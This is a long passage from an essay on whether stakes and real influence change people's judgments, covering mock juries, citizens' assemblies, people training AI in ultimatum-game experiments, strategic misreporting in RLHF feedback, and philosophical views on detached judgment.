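If a juror thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, she needs to be more than 90% sure of guilt to convict. Bornstein and McCabe reason that if jurors focus on protecting innocent people, a more severe penalty should make them demand more evidence. That would fit the Illinois result, since only the real juries could send anyone to prison.

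MacCoun objects that wrongful acquittals are also worse in a real trial, because a guilty person actually goes free. If both harms become ten times as large, the threshold stays at 90%. It changes only if one harm grows proportionally more than the other, which MacCoun sees no particular reason to expect. If both harms are zero, the formula gives no threshold, just as the theory of the single vote makes no prediction about an answer that can't affect the outcome.

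The formula can also fit the opposite result. Students judging someone accused of cheating on their own exam may have worried mainly about letting a cheat get away with it. If that worry raises *b* from 1 to 3 while *a* stays at 9, the threshold falls from 90% to 75%, and more students convict. Because the formula can explain either result afterwards, it isn't much use for predicting the next one.

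Research on penalty severity is also inconclusive. In an early experiment by Neil Vidmar, mock jurors acquitted most often when their only alternative was to convict the defendant of first-degree murder. Jonathan Freedman and colleagues objected that the law often requires more evidence for more serious charges, so the jurors might have been responding to the evidence requirement rather than the penalty. When they made the required evidence the same for every charge, they found no sign that severe penalties reduced convictions. Martin Kaplan, who had run the exam experiment with Krupa, replied that the crucial question was whether jurors believed the consequences were real.

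More recent evidence suggests that the direction of the effect depends on which consequence people have in mind. In *When Consequences Have Weight*, Ditchfield, Guyll and Madon (2024) showed 160 people a fake surveillance video and led them to believe that they were witnesses in a real criminal case. Before the witnesses said whether a suspect was the culprit, an administrator drew their attention to a possible bad consequence either of identifying the suspect or of not doing so. The witnesses became less likely to make whichever decision they had been warned about, and their later answers suggested that they were unaware of this influence. All of them thought the case was real and each decided alone, so the study didn't test whether real consequences change a group's verdict.

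The same could happen with the woman who has stopped taking her medication. A group that knows its answer will become a rule for real chatbots has more reason to worry both about chatbots betraying people's confidence and about chatbots staying silent while someone comes to harm. We can't predict whether the group will become more willing to tell the brother without knowing which worry will grow more. A moderator who mentions only one of these dangers could sway the group without anyone noticing.

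## Do citizens' assemblies with real influence reason better?

The jury experiments mostly compared verdicts, and we can't tell from a verdict how well a group reasoned. Researchers who study minipublics have tried to measure the reasoning itself, in forums that range from having no influence to making binding decisions.

### Hot and cold deliberation

Fung (2003), in *Recipes for Public Spheres*, calls deliberation "hot" when participants have a lot at stake and "cold" when they have little. The argument for cold deliberation is that people with little to gain or lose are dispassionate, open-minded and less likely to arrive with fixed positions. Fung prefers hot deliberation because he expects it to attract more people and keep them coming back. He also thinks they will put more energy into the discussion, which makes it more thorough and creative, and will push harder for the results to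 be carried out.

Fung treats influence over public decisions, which he calls empowerment, as a design choice separate from participants' stakes. His distinction roughly matches the one between consequentiality and personal stake. But he notes that influence usually raises people's stakes, and he sometimes uses "hot" for forums that have both.

He also thinks heat may improve one part of good deliberation and damage another. People deliberate *rationally* when they work out which options serve their interests and values, and *reasonably* when they hold back their own interests because someone else has a better claim. A person with a lot at stake has more reason to work out what she wants, but may be less willing to drop a proposal because others are needier. But if the group can't act until it agrees, high stakes may push people towards a fair compromise.

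Fung knew of no empirical evidence on hot and cold deliberation. Twenty years later, in *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) still knew of none for the common belief that people deliberate better when they expect to have influence. They suspected that expecting influence could make deliberation worse, because people close to power may act strategically to help their preferred option win. In 2004, for example, a citizens' assembly in British Columbia had to write a referendum question on electoral reform. Towards the end, members faced pressure to join a consensus so that the assembly would have as much influence as possible on the referendum.

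Their other example is a forum on climate change. The most committed sceptics behaved strategically while decision-makers were in the room, and left once they realised their views wouldn't prevail. The group's reasoning improved after they had gone. Yet Niemeyer and colleagues rated this forum as having no connection to any formal decision. The sceptics may have thought they had more influence than they did, or they may have been responding to an important audience.

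### Do a group's reasons match its conclusions?

To test these ideas, Niemeyer and colleagues used the *Deliberative Reason Index* (DRI), which measures how consistently a group's agreement on reasons matches its agreement on what to do. Before and after the discussion, each participant privately rates about 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a short list of possible actions. For every pair of participants, the researchers then calculate two correlations, one between their ratings and one between their rankings. Each correlation runs from −1 for opposite answers to 1 for the same answers.

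Suppose a group is drafting the rule for chatbots that would cover the woman who has stopped taking her medication. The statements include "People must be able to trust a chatbot with a secret" and "A family can't help if it doesn't know". The possible actions include telling the brother, keeping the secret and urging the woman to tell him herself. Two pairs of participants might look like this:

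| Pair | Agreement on reasons | Agreement on actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Carla and Dev | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Ana and Ben disagree about almost everything, but their disagreement is consistent because they want different rules for different reasons. Carla and Dev share most of their reasons but rank the actions quite differently, which suggests at least one of them isn't taking all of those reasons into account.

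Niemeyer and Veri explain in a handbook chapter how to turn these gaps into a score between −1 and 1. They plot each pair on a graph, measure its distance from the line of perfect consistency, and compare the average distance with the largest possible average. For a large group, their formulas simplify to

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap).

If we apply this to the two pairs alone, the average gap is 0.45 and the DRI is 0.1. Now suppose that discussion brings Carla's and Dev's rankings closer together, so that their agreement on actions rises to 0.5. Their gap shrinks to 0.2 and the DRI rises to 0.7, even though Ana and Ben disagree as much as ever. (In practice, four people form six pairs, and 12 people form 66.)

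The largest change in the data came from a citizens' jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia, who discussed what to do about a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. They largely agreed beforehand that the forest and the nearby reefs mattered, but their rankings of the options didn't reflect this agreement. Niemeyer and Veri blame campaigners, who had focused the public debate on a few emotive and misleading claims. The jury's DRI rose from about zero to 0.49. Participants' opinions on the statements changed relatively little, but the group, which had favoured upgrading the road, ended with a strong majority for closing it.

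Because the DRI doesn't require a correct answer, it suits value questions better than most measures of judgment. But it measures consistency, so a group whose members all believed the same falsehood could score well. Niemeyer and colleagues also accept that a group could raise its score by unconsciously adopting a framework provided by experts, although they think this is unlikely when participants hear from several sides. Vague survey statements that are easy to agree with can also make the score before deliberation too high, while leaving out important considerations can make it too low, so comparing scores across topics is risky.

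Researchers have started to give the same kind of survey to AI systems. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), language-model agents rate considerations and rank options, read a transcript of their discussion, and then take the survey again.

### Influence in the first 19 forums

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the DRI to 19 forums and rated each forum's influence on a five-level scale. The table shows the average change at each level, calculated from their results for individual forums.

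| Intended influence | Forums | Average change in DRI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | +0.11 |
| Unsolicited submission to decision-makers | 4 | +0.34 |
| Through the wider public, such as referendum voters | 1 | −0.05 |
| Official advice | 11 | +0.10 |
| Direct decision | 1 | +0.13 |

Reasoning did not consistently improve more in forums with more influence. The four forums that could only send an unsolicited submission improved the most, but participants in all four also spent time at the start working out their own rules for the discussion, which happened in only five of the 11 advisory forums. Niemeyer and colleagues call such activities *group building*. In their statistical analysis, group building had the largest effect of any design feature, while influence on its own had practically none.

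This average may combine two opposite effects. Niemeyer and colleagues also rated each issue's complexity from 1 to 4, based on how many options were open, how technical the issue was and how large an area it covered. They estimate that each extra level of influence goes with a DRI 0.25 higher for the simplest issues, about the same at a complexity of 3, and 0.07 lower at 3.5. Perhaps people who care about winning find it easier to ignore inconvenient considerations when there are many.

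The evidence for this pattern is thin. The differences were significant only between the lowest and highest levels of influence, and most forums had a complexity of about 3, where influence hardly mattered. Only four of the 19 forums had a complexity below 2, and one of them was the only forum whose outcome directly became a decision, about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The estimate for simple issues therefore depends heavily on a few unusual cases.

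### Four combinations

*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (Veri and Niemeyer, 2025) added three Swiss forums on climate protection, bringing the total to 22 minipublics with 427 participants. These were all the minipublics in which anyone had measured the DRI. On average, the DRI rose by 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect. It rose significantly in 14 forums, fell significantly in one, and showed no clear change in the other seven. A rough calculation from the variation reported in the paper suggests that the true effect for most forums lies between −0.6 and 2.4 standard deviations, and that about one forum in eight makes reasoning worse.

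To explain this variation, Veri and Niemeyer used *qualitative comparative analysis*, a method that looks for combinations of features instead of estimating the separate effect of each one. They scored every forum from 0 to 1 on six features:

- whether the participants were lay citizens or *stakeholders*, meaning people with a direct interest in the issue
- how much group building there was
- how long the forum lasted
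- whether it held a vote
- how much influence it had
- how complex the issue was

They then searched for combinations that reliably went with a large gain in the DRI, and separately for combinations that reliably went with little or no gain. Both searches are necessary because a forum may fail for reasons that aren't the opposite of what makes other forums succeed.

| Influence | Other features | Did reasoning improve? |
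|---|---|---|
| High | Lay citizens, simple issue | Yes |
| Low | Lay citizens, long process, group building, no vote | Yes |
| High | Stakeholders | No |
| Low | Short process, vote, no group building | No |

In this study, influence has no single effect on how well groups reason. The abstract lists "a high impact of minipublics on decision-making processes" among the features that go with weaker reasoning, but high influence also appears in one combination of features that went with stronger reasoning. Low influence likewise appears in one combination of each kind.

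Veri and Niemeyer use the deliberation on the Fremantle bridge as their example of lay citizens with high influence and a simple issue. In a single day, the group's DRI rose from 0.21 to 0.34. They suggest that practical questions like this don't divide people along ideological lines or particularly attract or put off people with strong views. The result supports Fung's hope that people take a forum seriously when it has power, but it doesn't show that the power caused the improvement, because the group might have reasoned just as well if the decision had been hypothetical.

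Lay citizens' reasoning improved even when they had little influence, provided they had enough time, built a group and didn't vote. This matters for a value reference because it suggests that groups can learn to connect their reasons to their conclusions even when they don't expect to decide anything. Veri and Niemeyer think that time and group building work together, because less educated or less informed participants need both to become confident enough to take part. They also suspect that voting works against group building by pushing people to choose between fixed options.

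The evidence that stakeholders with high influence failed comes from only two forums. One was about regulating biobanks in Western Australia and included members of support groups for people with genetic conditions. The other, ForestERA, assessed landscapes in New Mexico and included landowners and government agencies. In both cases, a forum of lay citizens also deliberated on the same topic with the same level of influence.

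| Forum | Change in DRI, lay citizens | Change in DRI, stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Biobanks, Western Australia | +0.29 | −0.07 |
| ForestERA, New Mexico | +0.13 | +0.08 |

Both groups of lay citizens improved significantly and neither group of stakeholders did. A difference in influence can't explain this, because all four groups could give official advice. Personal stake, or some other difference between the kinds of people involved, is a more likely explanation. Veri and Niemeyer argue that stakeholders reason especially badly when they also have power, but there was no low-influence stakeholder forum to compare these two with. The four groups also had only 50 measured participants in total, and the difference in New Mexico was small.

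Veri and Niemeyer illustrate the last combination with a two-day forum in Valsamoggia, Italy, where an improvised vote interrupted the discussion. Participants stopped talking through the issue and began defending fixed positions, and the DRI fell slightly. Many labelling sessions are also short and end in a vote, with little influence and no group building.

### What 22 forums can't show

Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, so the 22 forums leave at least 42 combinations unobserved. For example, no forum combined a vote with group building, so we don't know whether voting is harmful in itself or only in groups that haven't learned how to talk to each other. Veri and Niemeyer also set the threshold for including a combination at a single forum, so one unusual forum could produce a finding. They accept that their results apply specifically to these cases.

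By Veri and Niemeyer's measure of coverage, the two successful combinations account for 72% of the improvement. The two unsuccessful ones account for only 38% of the failures to improve, so most of those failures have some other cause.

Nobody assigned influence to these forums at random. An authority may let citizens make the final decision about a bridge but not about gene editing, and a bridge is easier to discuss. Comparing forums within the same study might have been fairer, but among the first 19 forums, those in the same study always had the same level of influence. Any comparison between forums with high and low influence therefore also compares different topics, organisers and surveys.

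The ratings also describe the influence organisers intended, which may differ from what participants expected. The climate sceptics behaved strategically in a forum rated as having no influence. By contrast, Niemeyer and colleagues gave an experiment in Uppsala, Sweden, the second-highest rating because decision-makers had agreed to consider the outcome, but they also report that the low prospect of direct influence discouraged some people from taking part. If expectations affect how people reason, these ratings could hide the effect or create a false one.

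The Uppsala study was an experiment, but it tested group building rather than influence. The first group heard a briefing on how to deliberate, while the second worked out its own rules and had mindfulness training. A control group answered the surveys without deliberating. The DRI rose by 0.19 in the first group and 0.24 in the second, and fell in the control group. A similar experiment on influence would give two groups the same topic, time and moderators, but tell only one that officials would act on its conclusions. Kerr and colleagues came closest to this with their mock juries, but they didn't measure whether jurors' reasons matched their conclusions.

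### Who accepts the invitation

Influence can also change who agrees to attend an assembly. For *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, Jacquet (2017) interviewed 34 people who had turned down invitations to three Belgian minipublics. He identified six kinds of reason for refusing, one of which was that the minipublic would have no impact on the political system. The others were a focus on private life, doubts about their own political competence, dislike of public meetings, scheduling conflicts and alienation from politics. He also cites an American survey of people who weren't interested in attending a deliberative event. One of the four reasons they chose most often was that it wouldn't lead to a binding decision.

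About 3% of the people contacted for each of the three Belgian minipublics agreed to take part. Citizens' groups ran two of them and a provincial government ran the third, so official backing made no visible difference to the response rate. But the citizens' groups phoned people while the government sent letters, which could have hidden a difference.

Experiments on willingness to attend give more direct evidence. *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, by Kübler and Rochat, reviews several, including one by Abbott and Touchton (2023) on meetings where residents decide how to spend public money. People were more interested in attending when the budget was larger and the decision more binding. But the meetings were hypothetical, and interest is a poor guide to attendance. In the three Swiss municipalities Kübler and Rochat studied, any citizen can attend an assembly that passes local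 laws and approves the budget, but only about 4 to 5% do.

Surveys in Finland and Germany found that people prefer deliberative forums to advise rather than decide. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Abbott and Touchton's result, because someone may want a binding say herself but not want a group of strangers to make the final decision.

Real influence may also change who takes part. Niemeyer and colleagues cite Julia Jennstål's (2018) research on the Uppsala forum, which found that the low prospect of direct influence put off people inclined to seek it. Drawing on the same research, Veri and Niemeyer suggest that higher stakes attract people who want influence and deter those who dislike conflict. If so, an assembly with real power may include more people who are intent on getting their way.

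A small change in acceptance rates can greatly change who joins an assembly. Suppose 20% of the population are keen to influence policy. If they accept invitations at the same 3% rate as everyone else, they make up 20% of the volunteers. If a promise of influence raises their rate to 9% and leaves everyone else's at 3%, they make up 43%. The assembly might then reach a different conclusion even if the promise didn't change how any individual reasons. Organisers who balance the group by age, gender and region might not notice, because eager and reluctant people can have the same demographic profile.

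Influence can also make a group more representative. Fung reports that open meetings on crime and basic infrastructure attracted a disproportionate number of poor and less educated people, who are usually under-represented in politics. He attributes this to the subject of the meetings and to the expectation that they would produce results. A forum without influence may lose these people and keep those who enjoy discussing politics for its own sake.

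Some people also drop out of the data later. The 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied had 722 participants, but their analysis includes only the 387 who completed the surveys. Someone who leaves because the exercise seems pointless, or because her side is losing, may never answer the second survey.

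## What changes when people know that their answers will shape an AI system?

A citizens' assembly affects policy only if an authority acts on its advice. Judgments about AI can have a more direct effect, because a developer can train a model on them. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people first choose the better of two chatbot responses. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to give responses that the reward model scores highly. An annotator who prefers the response that keeps the woman's medication secret may therefore make real chatbots a little more discreet, and knowing this may change the annotator's choice.

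### Turning down money to teach a machine

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game to test whether people answer differently when they know their answers will shape an AI system. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often turn down less than $3.

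The 213 participants in the first experiment each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from a person. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a follow-up session. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

People who thought they were training an AI accepted fewer offers of $1 to $3, which the researchers classed as unfair, but about as many offers of $4 to $6. It made no significant difference whether an offer came from a person or an AI.

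Participants could have rejected low offers for their own benefit, since a fairer AI would make them better offers in the follow-up session. The second experiment, with 335 people, therefore added a group who knew that only other participants would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face it themselves. The table gives rough effect sizes, calculated from the test statistics.

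| Experiment | Who would face the AI | People training it | People in the control group | Fall in acceptance of unfair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The participant | 110 | 103 | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Second | The participant | 127 | 101 | 0.62 standard deviations |
| Second | Other people | 107 | 101 | 0.69 standard deviations |

Participants gave up little money by rejecting unfair offers. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $2 offer cost them 10 cents if that round was chosen. If every amount appeared equally often, rejecting all the unfair offers cost 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to give up larger sums.

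Money was at stake for the control groups as well, so these experiments add a second consequence, the effect on an AI, to a choice that already had a financial one. They therefore don't compare a real choice with a hypothetical one. An annotator who marks "keep the secret" on a benchmark item usually faces neither consequence.

### Habit, reflex or decision?

People training an AI still rejected more unfair offers when the researchers removed the webcam icon. The icon could have made people stand up for fairness simply by making them feel watched. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies that address this and other explanations. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU.

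In Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, Kool explains that the change also persisted when participants came back two or three days later, although the researchers had told them that they were no longer training an AI. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a first session of about five minutes. Participants may have wanted to be consistent, or they may have decided in the first session what counted as a fair offer and seen no reason to change their minds.

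WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior* describes an even more surprising variation, in which some people learned that nobody in the study would face the AI they had trained. The results were still much the same. If people rejected unfair offers only to improve how the AI treated someone, the effect should have shrunk or disappeared both here and in the later session. Any mention of training an AI may make people think about fairness. The researchers didn't ask participants for their motives, but Kool told WashU that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

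In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tried to separate intuition from calculation by reversing the AI's role. In three experiments, participants trained an AI that would respond to offers instead of making them. In the follow-up session, either they or other participants would make offers to it. A participant who expected to make those offers had a financial reason to accept $2 now, because she would get the $2 and also teach the AI to accept low offers, which would let her keep $8 for herself later.

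Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition, shaped by social norms, than on working out what pays. But someone could also reject the money after thinking carefully and deciding that an AI shouldn't learn to accept bad deals, even if she would profit from it. To tell intuition from careful thought, researchers would need evidence about how people reached their choices as well as what they chose.

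More recent experiments suggest that many people don't react to AI training. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) studied the consent notices that privacy rules increasingly require. In the first experiment, some participants could choose whether to opt in to training and whether to read how their choices would train an AI for future participants. Most opted in, but most didn't read the explanation. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In the second experiment, participants spent a similar amount of time reading a detailed explanation as a brief one, and their behaviour changed in similar ways.

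People who chose to read the explanation may have cared more about fairness from the start, which could explain some of the gap between readers and non-readers. It can't explain the 2023 results, because the researchers assigned people to the training groups at random. Whatever the cause, a dataset collected under a single consent notice can mix answers from people who took the notice in with different answers from people who didn't. Participants in the Quebec tree survey similarly differed in how far they believed the authorities would listen. A team that tells its annotators "your answers may be used to improve AI systems" can't assume that they have all taken this in.

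### Bias or better evidence?

Treiman and colleagues consider the changed behaviour a problem because developers often assume that training data reflect how people normally act. Their concern is justified for a system that has to predict or fit in with human behaviour. Treiman gave Government Technology the example of people who drive especially carefully because they know they are training a self-driving car. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that had learned only perfect driving might be more dangerous.

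A value reference has a different purpose. Someone who takes $2 because it's better than nothing hasn't judged the offer to be fair, and she may not want an AI to make such offers to thousands of other people. An annotator might tell the brother about the medication if she were his friend, but still want chatbots to keep secrets, because people may stop confiding in chatbots that they expect to inform on them. Asking her to think about the AI brings her closer to the question the value reference is supposed to answer. On this view, the control group's choices are less relevant.

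This argument is weaker because the effect persists. If people reject unfair offers even when nobody in the study will face the AI, and keep doing so after the training has ended, their choices may only show which norm came to mind, rather than a view about how an AI should behave.

Participants in the 2023 experiments also didn't know how the AI would learn. An AI that tried to propose splits people consider fair would learn from a rejection to offer more. One that copied responders would learn to reject low offers itself, and one that maximised its own earnings would learn to offer just enough to avoid rejection. Participants who wanted the same thing from the AI might therefore have made different choices because they guessed differently about how it would learn.

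The changed answers are probably better evidence of how people think an AI should behave than of how they would act themselves. They are weak evidence of a considered view, because the participants decided alone, with a few cents at stake, and never had to defend their choices to anyone who disagreed.

People may also have aims that the developer doesn't share. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Within 16 hours, users had deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft had to withdraw it. Because those users knew their behaviour would shape the system, their messages were worse evidence of what most people wanted from it.

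### Exaggerating to move an average

Even people with good intentions can have a reason to misreport their views. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should establish whether annotators' answers are genuine preferences before asking how to combine them. But the way a developer combines answers can also affect which answers people give. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that when annotators disagree, fitting a single reward model to their choices amounts to combining their preferences.

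Suppose three people rate how readily a chatbot should tell a family member about a health risk, from 0 (never) to 10 (always). The developer will train the chatbot to match the average. Farah's honest rating is 3, Greg's is 4 and Hana's is 8, so the honest average is 5. Each wants the chatbot to match their own honest rating as closely as possible.

Hana can raise the average to 5.67 by answering 10. If Farah expects this, she can answer 0 and lower the average to 4.67. Greg, who wants a 4, can then get it by answering 2.

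| | Honest rating | Strategic rating |
|---|---|---|
| Farah | 3 | 0 |
| Greg | 4 | 2 |
| Hana | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 4 |

At this point, nobody can get a better result by changing only their own answer. The average has moved by one point, but the answers now range from 0 to 10 instead of 3 to 8. A researcher who used them as a value reference would think the three people disagreed twice as much as they do.

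If the developer used the middle rating instead of the average, the honest answers would give a 4 straight away. Hana couldn't raise it by answering 10, because Greg's rating would still be in the middle. She could change the result only by answering below 4, which would move it further from what she wants. Economists call a rule *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences.

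With a thousand annotators, Hana's switch from 8 to 10 would raise the average by only 0.002, so she has little to gain by exaggerating unless many others do the same. The incentive is much stronger when three or five people judge each item, provided they expect their ratings to affect a model. It also matters whether they understand how the developer will combine their answers, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) emphasises.

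There is good evidence that people adjust their feedback to what they know about an algorithm. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. The researchers told half the participants that they would get personalised recommendations at the end, and told the rest only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's musical preferences. After a warm-up session, participants read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Those who read that it learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes" used these buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it learned mainly from listening time.

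People who expected recommendations also behaved differently on almost every measure from those who didn't. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms. Some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. Most of this is an attempt to improve the user's own recommendations, which is different from pulling a shared chatbot away from what other people want. But it does show that people can "like" a song to influence what the algorithm recommends, as well as to show that they enjoyed it.

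### Training methods that resist misreporting

A chatbot's behaviour involves many features, such as discretion, warmth and caution, which gives people more ways to misreport than a single scale does. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model each annotator's preferences as weights on such features. They prove that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. For one of them, they construct a case in which a single annotator who disagrees with everyone else pretends to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. This gives her so much influence that the trained model can be almost as bad as possible for the group.

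However, Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a fully strategyproof method achieves no more than 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit, where *k* is the number of annotators (a third with three annotators). The proof builds on a classic theorem about voting. Roughly, a rule that nobody can manipulate has to either follow one fixed person's wishes or choose between two fixed options, and either can be terrible for the group.

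Their method leaves annotators little to gain by misreporting. It estimates each annotator's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and then chooses the model's behaviour cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. The limit on what an annotator can gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The guarantee holds only if the model can vary each feature independently. That may not be possible for a chatbot, which often can't be more discreet about a danger without also being less cautious.

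Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, under similar assumptions about preferences, people can't gain by exaggerating if the developer decides each question separately and counts only which option each person prefers. Labeling a yes-or-no benchmark item by majority vote works in much the same way.

A majority vote ignores how much people care. Suppose keeping secrets would make Farah and Greg each better off by 1 point, while telling the family would make Hana better off by 10. Farah and Greg would win the vote, although the group would gain 10 points from Hana's choice and only 2 from theirs. An annotator might also misreport her view on one item if she expected the model to generalise from her answer to other items.

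Wojtowicz and colleagues also study *random dictatorship*, in which the developer picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a lie could only make the result worse for the person chosen. They prove that a single model can give everyone the same benefit, on average, as the random draw would, so the developer doesn't have to risk letting one eccentric participant decide everything.

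Payments could also encourage honesty. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* proves that, without payments, groups usually gain by misreporting when the developer tries to maximise their total benefit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses older methods that pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's, which can reward honesty even when no right answer is available. But Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

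All these guarantees assume that people try to get the model they want. They don't cover an annotator who says "keep the secret" because it sounds principled. As in the general model of influence and satisfaction, she may care too little about her small effect on the AI system to change her answer.

### Public input that changed a system

In WeBuildAI (2019), an early project, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that redistributes surplus food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations helped design an algorithm for deciding where each donation should go. Each participant chose between pairs of possible recipients, and the researchers used these choices to build a model of that person's priorities. For every donation, each model ranked the possible recipients, and the algorithm combined the rankings by giving recipients points for their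 position in each one.

Participants knew they were designing a system for their own community, and some had a personal stake in it. An organisation that received food could have benefited from choosing recipients like itself. The point system, a Borda count, would not have prevented this, because people can often help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite research showing that standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences by Borda count too.

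Four years later, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran a larger project called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, a website where people can agree or disagree with one another's statements, to propose and vote on rules for an AI chatbot. *CALMA* (2025) describes how Anthropic distilled the votes into a "constitution", a written list of principles for training a model.

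The invitation to choose rules for a chatbot gave participants some reason to think that their votes would affect one. Anthropic trained a model on their principles, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says it performed as well as, or even better than, a model trained on the company's own list. This was a research model, but in 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process had no formal guarantees and didn't draw on established research on combining people's preferences.

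In OpenAI's 2025 study of its Model Spec, participants' answers were less closely tied to consequences. The company decided which changes to adopt only after the study, so it could have promised participants at most that it would consider their views. If it had made that promise, participants who took it seriously would have had quite different beliefs about the task from those who saw it as just another online survey.

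None of these projects randomly assigned some participants to be told that their answers wouldn't be used, so the results can't show whether expecting to influence an AI changed what people said. They do show that the distinction between a value reference and a real decision isn't always clear. *CoVal* reuses the answers from OpenAI's study, so some of the benchmark's judgments may come from people who thought they were helping to decide how a real chatbot should behave.

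## Should a model be measured against judgments made with nothing at stake?

Experiments can show that consequences change people's answers, but not which answers we should measure a model against. If someone's moral judgment changes once she has something to lose, her earlier judgment could be fairer.

### The case for a detached judge

In 1951, the philosopher John Rawls proposed that philosophers test their moral principles against what he called *considered judgments*. According to *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, people making such a judgment must be safe from punishment for it and have no immediate personal gain from it, because fear and partiality make it harder to see what is just.

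In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) says we can set aside judgments that we make hesitantly, in fear or distress, or with something to gain from one of the answers. The remaining "considered judgments" are those of someone with the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. Philosophers use them as the starting point for *reflective equilibrium*, a method of adjusting principles and judgments to each other until they agree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, people can give up even a confident judgment in the process, so considered judgments are evidence and not a final answer.

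Two centuries earlier, Adam Smith had a similar idea in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. From where he sat writing, a whole landscape seemed no bigger than his window, and he could judge its real size only by imagining himself somewhere else. He thought that our own interests look too large for the same reason. To compare them fairly with another person's, we have to imagine how both look to a third person with no particular connection to either of us, whom Smith called the *impartial spectator*.

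An annotator reading about the woman who has stopped taking her medication is close to being that third person. The annotator isn't the woman who wants privacy, the brother who wants to know, or a company that fears a lawsuit. On this view, a labelling session is a good place to find out what is right because nobody in it has a personal stake in the answer.

### Impartial judgments can have effects

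Rawls and Smith both wanted judges with no personal stake in the outcome, but neither wanted judgments that affected no one. A court judge, for example, can send someone to prison without gaining anything from the verdict. Rawls's 1951 essay does require the judge to be "immune" from the consequences of the judgment, but the judgment can still change other people's lives.

The essay even excludes judgments on hypothetical cases. Rawls wanted judgments from people who were trying to settle an actual conflict of a familiar kind and had had a chance to think about it. No answer about the fictional brother would qualify, however impartial the annotator. Rawls doesn't repeat this condition when he defines considered judgments in *A Theory of Justice*, and philosophers who use reflective equilibrium now rely heavily on invented cases, including trolley problems. The earlier rule still shows that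 he didn't think a judgment had to be free of consequences to be impartial.

Adam Smith gives a reason to think that measuring a model against judgments made with nothing at stake could do harm. He imagines a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man says how sorry he is, reflects on how fragile life is, wonders what the disaster will do to trade, and then sleeps soundly. If he expected to lose his little finger the next day, he wouldn't sleep at all. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save his finger. Smith thinks conscience corrects our selfishness when other people's happiness depends on what we do, but that we don't always feel the need to correct our indifference when it doesn't.

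Like the man hearing the news, an annotator has nothing of her own to protect, so she has less selfishness to correct. But nothing depends on her answer either, so she may not care very much. This fits one result from the jury experiments, in which testimony in favour of an accused student led to milder penalties only among people who thought their opinion might affect the case.

### What an outsider may miss

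Critics of detached judgment can argue that annotators may overlook problems they won't face themselves, as well as being indifferent. An annotator might think that the chatbot should tell a relative whenever someone's health is at risk, because a warning seems harmless to someone whose own family won't hear about every missed pill. Or she might say that it should keep the secret because loyalty sounds admirable, though someone else would have to live with the result. People who depend on a household chatbot have more reason to notice these problems.

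They may also know things that she doesn't. The woman may have stopped her medication because of side effects that her doctor has dismissed. Her brother may remember how quickly she became ill the last time. Rawls held that a competent judge should understand the interests in conflict, preferably from experience and otherwise by imagining them as the judge's own. He also required that everyone concerned have a fair chance to present their side.

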